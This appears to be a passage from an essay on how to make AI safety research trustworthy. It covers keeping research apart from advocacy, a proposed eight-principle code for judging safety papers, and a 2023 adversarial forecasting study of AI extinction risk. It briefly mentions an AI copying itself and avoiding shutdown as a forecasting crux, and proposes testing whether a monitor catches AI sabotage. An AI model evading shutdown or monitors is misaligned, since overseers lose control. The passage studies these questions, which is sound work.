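Leicht's advice implies that research groups and campaigns should have separate staff, names and donors, so that readers can trust a measurement without wondering which policy it is meant to support. The evidence that such separation helps is mixed. When the American Physical Society's council added its own opinion on Star Wars to a technical study, the programme's managers used the opinion to question the study. But in the experiment with an invented climate scientist, members of the public seldom thought less of him for supporting a policy.

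Separation works less well when the groups share a funder. Leicht reports that senior officials already watch for links between AI safety donors' money and policy advocacy, and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to major donors. Two groups with different names and the same funder would not reassure them. In a field with few large donors, the reform would require new sources of money as well as separate organizations.

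Institutional neutrality could also silence people if employers took it too far. An organisation can decide not to campaign and still let its researchers sign letters in their own names, as universities do. If it forbids them to sign, it will look neutral, but outsiders will no longer learn from such letters what its experts believe.

### A code for judging the work

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for judging the research record, so that readers have less need to judge the researcher. Under these principles, researchers should, among other things, publish their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, disclose their funding and any special access to models, and get at least one hostile team to try to reproduce any major safety claim. A reviewer scores the paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle based on what the paper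 and its linked files show, and the author's opinion of a pause doesn't affect the score.

The demands increase with the stakes, as Douglas's argument would suggest. An early idea needs little more than a clear label and a list of uncertainties. A claim used to justify a model release or a government decision must meet all eight principles. Researchers may withhold dangerous details, but they must record what they withheld and why, and a committee that includes outsiders must approve the omission.

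Navaie's preliminary figures suggest that the field needs something of this kind. He examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent check of its main claim, though nine did discuss their own limitations. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%.

The evidence that the code itself would work is much thinner. Navaie scored eight well-known papers, and a second person scored three of them. They agreed on 83% of the scores, which shows that two people can apply the rules in roughly the same way, but not that papers with higher scores are more often right. Navaie acknowledges this and calls for a trial in which a journal or funder adopts the code for one group of researchers and compares them with another. He also admits that a rich company could produce impressive paperwork with little substance, and proposes random checks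 to deter this.

The code has a bias that its users would need to watch. Navaie wants readers to treat every claim of safety as false until it survives attack. That is a defensible judgement about which error is worse, but someone who fears the harm from delay will set a different standard. Reviewers could also apply the code unevenly, by demanding hostile replication only of studies that found monitors reliable. The rule about government decisions partly guards against this, because it also covers alarming findings that people use to argue for restrictions.

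Adoption is a further obstacle, because a lab that accepted hostile replication alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoided. Navaie therefore suggests that conferences make it a condition of acceptance, that regulators require it, or that funders set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. The last would be the easiest to try, because one donor could start it without anyone else's agreement.

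### Sceptics and worriers in the same study

An adversarial collaboration goes further than a code by making opponents design the test together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran the best-known example on AI risk in 2023 and published it in 2024. The results are too old to show what people think about AI now, but the study remains the most direct attempt to find out why they disagree.

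The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 worried participants were experts on AI or related risks. Most of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks they read each other's arguments, debated them, and searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

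| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The groups barely changed their views. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would report, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or one percentage point out of twenty.

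The two groups disagreed much less about the near future, and less about the very long term too. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI would become so powerful and how well people would respond in time. The institute also found signs of a deeper difference in outlook, with sceptics expecting the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and demanding strong evidence for anything else.

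Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, their forecasts don't measure how common each view is. The study also had no comparison group that read the same material without debating it, so the effect of the debate itself is unknown. But the study is fairly good evidence against the idea that each side holds its view only because it has never listened to the other. The participants listened to each other for two months, with no grant or job depending on their answers, and their forecasts still differed by a factor of more than 150.

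No follow-up with the same 22 people appears to have been published, but in 2025 the institute scored some early predictions from a larger tournament it held in 2022. In that tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts came closer on that question, but people who did better on the short-term questions overall were not consistently more or less worried about extinction.

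Supporters and opponents of a pause could use the same method on a question that can be answered sooner. They could choose a monitor, agree on what counts as sabotage and how many attempts the monitor must catch, and write down beforehand what each side would conclude from each possible result. The trial might take a few months, and a reader could check the outcome without knowing who had signed which letter.
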